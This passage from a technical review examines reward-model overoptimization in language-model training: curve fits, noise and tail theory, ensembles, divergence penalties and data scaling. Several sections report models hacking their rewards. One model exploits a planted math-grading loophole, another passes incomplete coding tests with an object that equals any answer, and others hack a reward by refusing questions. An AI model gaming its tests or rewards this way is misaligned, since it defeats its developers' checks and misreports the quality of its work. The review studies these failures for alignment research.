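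Under Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal if it disappears under mere selection. Best-of-n sampling only selects among the model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. If that change added a causal failure, reinforcement learning should earn less gold reward than best-of-n sampling at the same proxy reward. It did earn less early in training, but not when its gold reward later peaked, at a higher level than best-of-n sampling reached. This evidence is weak either way, because reinforcement learning can also be seen as selection, since it raises the probability of some of the original model's answers relative to others.

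*On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) divides the causal category further into structures, including a shared cause and a cascade. A single coefficient is therefore less likely to capture the category.

A result from Gui and colleagues implies that fitting best-of-n curves more closely would not show which mechanism produced them. If Q(u) is the average true reward of a model's answers at percentile u of proxy reward, then the expected true reward of the best of n answers is the average of Q(u) with weights n·uⁿ⁻¹, the same density that gave the formula for KL divergence. So Q determines the whole curve. The curve can't have more turning points than Q, and it can fall only if Q falls somewhere. Two mechanisms that produce the same Q also produce the same curve at every n, so an experimenter has to change something other than n to tell them apart.

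### A test of the noise-only explanation

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether regressional failure alone could explain what happens to real reward models. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They then drew 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts and used best-of-n sampling.

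If normal noise is the only problem, a single number determines both how often the proxy agrees with the gold reward model about two answers and how much of the proxy's gain is real. Wen and colleagues solved this relation numerically, but it also has a simple form:

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

With a proxy that is 75% accurate, the true gain from optimization would be half the gain measured by the proxy. The fraction would be about a tenth at 60% accuracy and about nine-tenths at 90%. A developer could then predict the result of optimization from an ordinary accuracy test.

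The real pairs did not all follow this relation, and proxies with similar accuracy could behave quite differently. Gold reward hardly fell as n increased when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, but it clearly fell for nearly all the proxies when that model was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Wen and colleagues infer that regressional failure dominates in the first case and that more complex Goodhart effects play a part in the second.

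The fall rules out the noise-only model, under which more selection always helps. But it doesn't show that the remaining failure is extremal, because Wen and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, reached their diagnosis by elimination. The absence of a fall is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the decline might begin at a larger n. Still, adding a formula to the regressional category produced a testable prediction, which failed for some pairs.

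### Experiments that could separate the mechanisms

A direct test would change one feature of an answer and keep the rest fixed. For length, an experimenter could write longer and shorter versions of the same answer with the same content and quality, then score each version with both the proxy and the gold reward model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, so the experiment should include lengths both inside and outside the range of the training comparisons. The mechanisms predict different results:

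| Change | Regressional | Extremal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad answers within the usual range of lengths | No consistent change in proxy reward | Proxy and gold reward still agree | Proxy reward rises without gold reward |
| Pad answers beyond that range | No consistent change in proxy reward | Proxy and gold reward separate | Proxy reward rises without gold reward |
| Add training comparisons of very long answers | Little effect on the noise | The fall starts later or disappears | Little effect unless the pairs separate length from content |

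It is hard to edit only one attribute of an answer. A language model that lengthens an answer may also correct its spelling or improve its tone, and the reward model may respond to those changes instead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. To test length, it would have a language model shorten a long answer and then lengthen the result, and would compare those two rewrites instead of comparing the shortened version with the original. If the language model always corrects spelling, both rewrites contain the corrections, and their effect on the reward cancels out. The method gives an unbiased estimate if the accidental changes are the same in both directions and add to the reward separately from length.

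Reber and colleagues found that comparing the average rewards of answers with and without a feature can be badly misleading for leading reward models. They suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This weakens any diagnosis of causal failure that relies on a correlation between length and reward. Such an artefact does less to explain why Singhal and colleagues' models wrote much longer answers after training, because optimization changed the length of those answers.

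Controlled edits have since become easier to make. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two language models rated edits that added or removed a single attribute, and the average scores were above 9 out of 10 for both additions and removals. But language models could miss, as judges, some of the accidental changes they make when rewriting. Both methods also show only what a reward model responds to, not what happens to true reward under optimization. To find how much of the fall each mechanism caused, an experimenter would have to correct the reward model's response to length and then measure the curve again.

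One could also lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does in best-of-n sampling. If the fall then disappeared, extremal failure would be the likely cause. The paper proves that this method can beat ordinary best-of-n sampling when the true reward is a linear function of an answer's features, under conditions it describes as strong. The proof does not explain why real reward models fail.

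Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had reward models score the same answers with and without the question. With the question, the best n for a reward model called Tulu was 64, and the share of correct answers showed no statistically clear decline at larger n. Without it, the best n was only 4, and the share of correct answers fell by 6 percentage points from n = 4 to n = 256. When they kept the question's place in the input but masked its content, the best n was 96 and the later drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

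Missing information therefore can't explain the decline by itself. An input format unlike those in training is a plausible cause, which would make the failure extremal in Gao and colleagues' sense. The failure fits Garrabrant's definition less well, because the inputs became unfamiliar when the researchers changed the format, before anyone selected for a high score. On a set of easier mathematics problems, the same change of format produced no clear decline.

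## Whether the fitted curves hold in other experiments

Gao and colleagues measured one family of models on one set of prompts, so other developers can use the results only if they hold in later experiments. The easiest test is whether gold reward rises and then falls. A harder one is whether it follows either of the two formulas from 2022. A developer could use the 2022 values of α and β without measuring them again only if later experiments also produced similar values.

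### Open models and noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, all derived from the Pythia family. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a separate project for simulating human feedback. Because people who compare answers often disagree, the researchers trained some proxies on clean labels and others on data with 25% of the labels reversed.

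Coste and colleagues found that gold reward rose and then fell under both best-of-n sampling and PPO, and that larger proxies and more comparisons helped, as Gao and colleagues had found in 2022. Their choice of gold reward model makes this more convincing, because Gao and colleagues had warned that their own results might not transfer because their reward models were similar to each other. However, Coste and colleagues compared the trends by eye and did not fit either formula, so they reproduced the shape of the curves but not the coefficients.

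The rise and fall under best-of-n sampling also depended on the labels. The researchers drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to 8.4 nats, or d = 2.9, just short of the 3.2 that Gao and colleagues reached. With clean labels the decline was hard to see in this range, so they used noisy labels to make it visible. If the parabola holds, a peak beyond d = 2.9 requires α to be more than 5.8 times β. Since noise seems to make the peak come at a smaller d, the coefficients probably depend on how reliable the labels are. Human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so a developer who used coefficients from an experiment with clean labels could stop optimizing too late.

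The main aim of the study was to find a remedy. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of each proxy on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They then optimized the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or an average that penalizes disagreement:

combined reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

If one copy badly overrates an answer, the average score may still be high, but the lowest score will not be, and the variance will be large. With noisy labels, best-of-n sampling on the plain average still led to a decline, while the rules that use the lowest score or the variance showed none up to n = 12,500. With PPO, those two rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to remove the decline, and lost a good deal of performance.

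With noisy labels, the ensembles raised the final gold reward from best-of-n sampling by up to about 75% over a single reward model, but the answers they selected beat the single model's on only about 58% of prompts. Still, combining scores differently was enough to remove the decline over this range. All five copies shared their training data and pretrained network, so the ensemble could catch mistakes that only some copies made, but would offer little protection against mistakes that every copy had learned from the same comparisons. Much of the decline therefore seems to have come from errors specific to one copy.

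### The same shape without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), treats the model's own probabilities as a reward:

implicit reward = b × log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Training widens the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers. The constant b controls how far the model can move, with smaller values letting it move further. Papers usually write b as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the 2022 formulas.

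*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of b. In place of the gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, but IPO showed little or no overoptimization at that size.

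These researchers fitted the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning to their win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. Gao and colleagues had used a quadratic in d for best-of-n sampling, so the new data could not show which of their two forms suits direct training. With 256 evaluation prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is too large to separate two similar curves. The new coefficients also cannot be compared with the 2022 ones, because win rates are limited to between 0% and 100% and rewards are not.

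The cause of the decline may also be different. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores unfamiliar answers that the language model produces during training. DPO generates no new answers, but its comparisons leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. A model that gives the first two answers a probability of one half each then satisfies the training objective no better than a model that gives a probability of one to the third, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. Finding the same curve under a different training method is good evidence that the pattern is general, but because different causes may produce that curve,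 it is weak evidence about the mechanism.

Later experiments also weaken the hope, raised in 2022, that a quick test of held-out error could replace measuring the curve. Among the five copies that Coste and colleagues trained, the one with the highest held-out error showed no decline, while others with lower error showed one. The differences in error were small, so a large difference might still be informative. In the direct-training experiments, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no discernible relation to the win rate among models of the same size. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results for reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. Those models did better on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers trained a language model against them.

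### Repeated rounds of training

The 2022 prediction that k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the gold reward assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. They did not fit the predicted formula to their results, but the results bear on both assumptions.

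In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters produced pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the AlpacaFarm gold reward model labelled them. The researchers trained a new proxy, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimized the language model against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They varied which comparisons they kept from earlier rounds, how they combined the reward models, and whether the language model started each round from its original or latest state.

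The coefficients almost certainly changed, because the proxies followed the gold reward more closely in later rounds. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence whichever comparisons the researchers had kept, as long as the language model restarted from its original state. Keeping all the comparisons worked best. Some of the improvement may come from having more data, since the first proxy learned from 1,000 comparisons, half the threshold that Gao and colleagues had found, and the fourth could learn from 4,000. But proxies that learned only from the newest 1,000 also did much better than the first, so fresh comparisons helped even when their number didn't increase, presumably because they covered the kind of answer the model was now giving.

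The prediction is for a model that continues from where the previous round stopped. When Wolf and colleagues did this, they got their worst results. The model overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The formula can explain some of this, because a round that goes further than exp(α/β) has a negative gain, and overshooting in every round adds up those losses. Wolf and colleagues also blame falling entropy, which the formula does not include. They mean that long training had left too little variety in the model's answers for further training to work with.

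The most reliable approach was to restart every round from the original model and carry over only the comparisons. This protects against earlier mistakes but also discards the gains from earlier optimization. Starting partway between the old and new models produced steady improvement but could not repair runs that had overoptimized badly.

Most methods gained little after the third round. The formula also implies shrinking gains, since the second, third and fourth rounds add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 times βd. This similarity is weak support for the formula, because the best runs restarted each time and so did not split a distance across rounds. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. The practical lesson for developers is to collect new comparisons and stop each round early, but the 2022 formula cannot yet be used to predict how much this will gain.

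### Collapse on tasks with checkable answers

All these experiments use another model's output in place of the true reward. In mathematics and programming, researchers can check answers more directly, and some of the declines they find are much more severe.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 mathematics problems. A loophole in the training set-up let the model earn reward without solving the problems. The researchers measured true reward on a version without the loophole. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. Two existing techniques for stabilizing training slowed the collapse, with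 true rewards of 0.39 and 0.44 after one pass, but both models also had zero true reward after two.

This curve rises and falls, but Deng and colleagues plotted it against training steps, so it does not test the 2022 formula. Their remedy suggests a limitation of any formula in d. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they allowed changes only along those directions. With one version of this method, true reward peaked at 0.541 and was still 0.510 after two passes. The method restricts the directions in which the parameters move, which KL divergence does not measure. If the result holds elsewhere, two runs at the same divergence could have very different true rewards. So far, the evidence comes from one small model with a planted loophole, in a study the researchers call preliminary.

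*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in programming. The proxy was an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. One let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The gold reward came from a complete set of tests. As the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

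A trainer who saw the gold results only up to the peak would have had little reason to worry. Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier warning by questioning the model at each checkpoint about a fixed set of solutions. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. The model got better at answering before it hacked often, and its scores helped predict later hacking even at checkpoints where little hacking was visible. For exploits like these, such questions may give a better warning than extending a curve from early results.

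### Why model size has different effects

Larger models overoptimize less in some experiments and more in others. The experiments also differ in what supplied the reward and what the researchers measured:

| Source of reward | Size of the language model or agent | Measure | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed learned reward model | 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters | Gold reward at each KL divergence | Peak at almost the same divergence |
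| The language model's own probabilities | 1 billion to 6.9 billion | GPT-4 win rate | Less overoptimization |
| Written rules for visual safety questions | 2 billion to 32 billion | Share of answers that a judge classed as hacking | Less hacking |
| Proxies in simulated environments | Agents of low and high capacity | Whether hacking appeared | More hacking |

The first two results, from Gao and colleagues and the direct-training experiments, are consistent. Gao and colleagues enlarged the language model but kept the reward model fixed. In DPO the same network serves as both, so a larger language model also means a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models reduced overoptimization in the 2022 experiments too.

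In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained models that take images and text as input either to answer a question or to refuse it as unsafe. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Under this reward, the share of answers that a 235-billion-parameter judge model classed as hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported the opposite in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), with sudden transitions as agents became more capable. According to Coste and colleagues, that paper gives examples of proxies that more capable agents hacked and low-capacity agents did not.

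Differences in the skill that exploits require could explain much of this conflict. Any model can learn to refuse questions, so small models can find that shortcut as easily as large ones. But a model must know that a program can redefine equality before it can pass a test with an object that equals everything. Beigi and colleagues began their study after noticing that larger models trained on proxy rewards started to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it. If models can do this only above a certain size, hacking that requires such reasoning could appear suddenly at that size, even though refusals become less common. None of these studies varied the difficulty of the exploit while keeping the task the same, which would test this explanation directly.

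The measured effect of model size also depends on the choice of measure. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the hacking rate fell by 57% between the smallest and largest models, but the average loss of quality, which the judge scored on a ten-point scale, fell by only 35%, from 0.98 to 0.64 points. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of answers were still worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning. These figures compare models after training, not at equal KL divergence. In the direct-training experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger ones under the same settings, so a small model can look more prone to hacking partly because training has changed it more.

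Even the training algorithm can change the effect of model size. In an extreme test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. With the DAPO algorithm, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, the rate stayed at 67–68%, and the share of harmless questions on which the model got worse rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

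A developer therefore can't count on a larger model to make up for a poor reward. When Yao and colleagues also rewarded agreement with a reference answer, average quality improved at every size. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way had a hacking rate of 16.6%, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter model's rate with the cruder reward.

### What a fitted curve can establish

In their survey, Wang and colleagues write that the scaling laws of 2022 prove Goodhart's law, and they call the eventual decline a "structural guarantee". A single clear decline does refute the idea that raising a learned reward always improves the answers. The decline has also recurred with other models, training methods and kinds of reward, which is a good reason to expect it again.

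No set of experiments can cover every flawed proxy, though, as a guarantee would have to. There are also exceptions. IPO showed almost no decline in the largest model, and two of the ensemble rules showed none under best-of-n sampling. More optimization might have produced a decline in these runs, but best-of-n sampling cannot produce one at any n when the proxy's only flaw is independent normal noise.

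A good fit also says little about what happens outside the measured range. Take the earlier example for reinforcement learning, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, and compare it with a quadratic curve:

R = d(0.6 − 0.2 log d)

R = 0.44 + 0.277d − 0.0182d²

Between d = 2 and d = 10, the two curves differ by at most 0.04, which noisy measurements could easily hide. Their peaks are also close, at 55 and 58 nats, so a developer could use either curve to decide when to stop. At d = 20, however, the first curve gives a gold reward of about 0.02 and the second gives −1.3. Measurements up to d = 10 therefore wouldn't show how large a later collapse would be.

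Proving that a decline must happen requires stating assumptions about the proxy and the optimizer and deriving the decline from them. According to Wang and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues did this in 2025 for methods that select among answers when a model is in use, showing that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of such methods, including best-of-n sampling. But this pattern can't be inevitable for every proxy. Independent normal noise is one exception, and according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues' own analysis also allows an immediate decline, or a decline followed by an improvement. Before relying on such a result, a developer would need to know which case describes their reward model.

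## Whether the theorems describe real reward models

A developer can partly check a theorem's assumptions before training a language model. The scores that a reward model gives to ordinary answers give some indication of how extreme its errors can be, and comparing scores with a sample of expert judgements shows how closely they follow quality. Researchers have run several such checks since 2024, with mixed results for the theorems.

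### Large errors at almost no cost in KL divergence

The argument in *Catastrophic Goodhart* depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the share of answers that a reward model overrates by more than t points is 1/t², for any t above 1. The reward model then overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000 points. Now change the language model so that it gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10 points, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. The KL divergence is

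0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

More extreme errors can be exploited with even less divergence. One answer in a trillion has an error above a million points, and giving such answers once in every 100,000 replies also adds at least 10 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Raising the threshold further can make the gain arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small.

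If the true reward is light-tailed, any model close to the starting model in KL divergence must have nearly the same average true reward. For a normally distributed true reward, a divergence of 0.08 nats allows the average to change by at most 0.4 standard deviations, and 0.00015 nats allows at most 0.02. A KL penalty therefore can't rule out a model that has an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than the starting model.

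The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. A run that samples a few million answers will almost certainly never produce one that occurs once in a trillion. According to the paper, training under an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, which would allow real improvement. The paper predicts more trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the model may then raise its proxy reward most by making its rare hacks more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

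Heavy-tailed error also makes selecting for very high scores ineffective. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the errors are the ones above, independent of quality. Answers that score above 3 have an average quality of about 0.8. The average falls to 0.2 for scores above 10 and to 0.02 for scores above 100, because an answer almost always needs a huge error to score that high, whatever its quality. Average quality can therefore rise and then fall as selection gets stricter, even when error and quality are unrelated.

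With light-tailed, independent error the conclusion reverses, and true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The reason is that the best model under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its proxy reward. If the proxy reward is quality V plus error X, that factor splits in two:

exp((V + X)/λ) = exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ)

When V and X are independent, the part that depends on X doesn't affect the distribution of V, so quality improves just as it would if the developer had optimized it directly. If quality is normal with a variance of 1, its average rises by 1/λ.

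The proof in the paper's appendix appears to be circular, because its last step assumes that the true reward grows without limit. The argument above proves the same conclusion, but only for error distributions with tails thinner than any exponential. If the probability of large errors falls off exactly exponentially, which the paper still counts as light-tailed, no best model exists once the penalty becomes too weak. Normally distributed errors meet the stricter condition, which the paper imposes in its related theorem about selection.

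### Whether real errors are light-tailed and independent

To find out which result applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

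Random sampling is unlikely to find answers that occur once in a trillion, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's ordinary output. The language model was so unlikely to write this sequence that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the model, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. This is good evidence that there was no easily found way to raise the reward substantially at low KL divergence, but it comes from one search method, and there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

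Independence is the weaker assumption, and the paper concedes that it seems to fail in practice. It gives an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is standard normal, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly. For middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score above 1 then have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.34, because most of them are middling answers with lucky noise. At extreme thresholds the average climbs back towards 1, the top of the noisy band. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but the best of the middling answers need the least luck, so they come to dominate.)

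An accuracy test on ordinary answers could easily miss this kind of error because the noise averages out. Light tails alone therefore don't give developers the guarantee they wanted.

A developer worried about tails can instead cap the reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But capping can introduce its own error. If a large loss and a ruinous one both reach the cap, a trading agent would have no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

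### Penalizing large changes in probability

Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence with one that reacts more strongly when an answer becomes far more probable than it was. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order a, where a is greater than 1:

D = 1/(a − 1) × log of the average, over answers from the starting model, of [π(y)/π₀(y)]ᵃ

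As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. With a = 2, the two exploits above both have a divergence of about 4.6 nats, compared with KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015, so moving further into the tail no longer achieves the same gain with less divergence.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget puts a finite limit on how much reward a model can gain. They assume that the chance of a reward above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/c)^θ) for some positive c and θ. This allows some heavy tails but excludes a tail of 1/t², which shrinks too slowly. For that tail, Hölder's inequality still gives a finite limit when the Rényi order is above 2. Both limits apply to the proxy reward that the developer optimizes, so they keep it from growing without bound but don't show that quality improves.

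To test the method, Zhang and colleagues had to make the reward's tails heavy artificially. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model whose scores they raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but greatly exaggerates the extremes. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward, which rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

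Because the ranking of answers stayed the same, best-of-n sampling would have chosen the same answers before and after the change. The collapse must therefore come from how reinforcement learning responds to the size of rewards. But the comparison probably favours the Rényi penalty. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty was also stronger. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

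In another experiment, the language model exploited weaknesses in an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for meaningless token patterns that it scored highly. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, and a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, those scores levelled off. A distribution can have a heavier tail than a normal distribution without being heavy-tailed, but the result shows that roughly normal scores on ordinary text aren't enough to predict how a reward model behaves under attack.

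### A definition based on correlation

Under Skalse and colleagues' strict definition, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, so the label can't separate a useful reward model from a dangerous one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from how designers choose a proxy, which is by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a score that tracks the goal in those conditions. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally.

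Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy in relation to a base policy, such as human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that fully optimizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed is hackable because the optimized cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

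Under the new definition, the proxy is not hackable in the earlier example with three options, where the true rewards were 0, 1 and 2 and the proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 3. If the base policy chooses each option equally often, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.98, and optimizing the proxy leads to the best option. But the definition can miss cases that most people would call overoptimization. If true reward rose from 0 to 1.5 and then fell back to 0.1, the proxy would not count as hackable, because the final policy would still earn more true reward than the base policy.

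The definition leads to a guarantee about true reward. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the squared probability ratio under the base policy, minus 1. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

One can write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A policy at divergence χ² can raise the average of that remainder by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

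For best-of-n sampling, the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ gives χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The guarantee for a normally distributed proxy with a correlation of 0.8 is then:

| n | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the error is independent normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 2.34 | None | 1.87 |

A developer who wanted the best guarantee would stop at about five answers. If the error were harmless noise, this would give up much of the available improvement. But the guarantee requires only finite variances, not independence or light tails, though the 1/t² tail just fails to meet even that condition. The guarantee also uses r, which developers can estimate from a sample of expert judgements because it depends on ordinary behaviour.

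The same inequality suggests a penalty. Instead of subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the proxy reward, one subtracts

√(1 − r²) × (standard deviation of the proxy reward) × √χ²

A proxy with a higher correlation needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues apply this penalty to both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes, together called its occupancy measure. They include situations because small changes in actions can lead to very different outcomes. In their simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, penalties on actions alone can't support a guarantee like the one above.

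They compared the penalties in five environments, training each version five times. The table gives the median true reward for each type of penalty at its best setting (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
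| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions |

In every environment, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing it without a penalty made the true reward much worse, which supports the definition. The remedy, a penalty on occupancy, closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward (−43.4) in the insulin simulation, where penalties on actions achieved nothing.

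The evidence is thinner for language models. When a chatbot gives only a single answer, its choice doesn't affect any later situations, so penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are identical, leaving only the choice between χ² and KL. The χ² penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer could not do. They found that the gold reward could also be hacked with enough optimization, so they didn't train a language model on it for comparison. They expect the choice between actions and occupancy to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

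### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their coefficients changed with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model and then tested it. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers suitable. The developer has M comparisons between answers and a KL budget of K nats. However the developer uses the comparisons, the average gain in true reward satisfies

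gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain separately by K and by M. For the KL budget, a standard inequality about averages under two distributions gives, for any positive number s,

gain ≤ K/s + sσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when s = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the current prompt. The developer can do no better than pick the best of these, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

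Suppose p is one in a thousand. With 3,000 comparisons, the data can support a gain of at most 1.97σ, and a budget above 1.9 nats can't raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the figures are 3.58σ and 6.4 nats, so a hundred times as much data less than doubles the limit. In this range and beyond, each tenfold increase in data supports roughly 2.3 more nats of optimization. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer who uses the M comparisons on every pair among about √(2M) answers can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large, even with noisy labels.

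Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and all 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. If the theory is right, this peak should grow in proportion to √(log M), apart from a constant.

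For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks (R²). A line in √M explained 80.3% and one in M only 57.1%, so slow, logarithmic growth clearly fits the experiment better. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and its difference from √(log M) was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fit this proxy slightly better, explaining 95.4% against 95.1%. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M.

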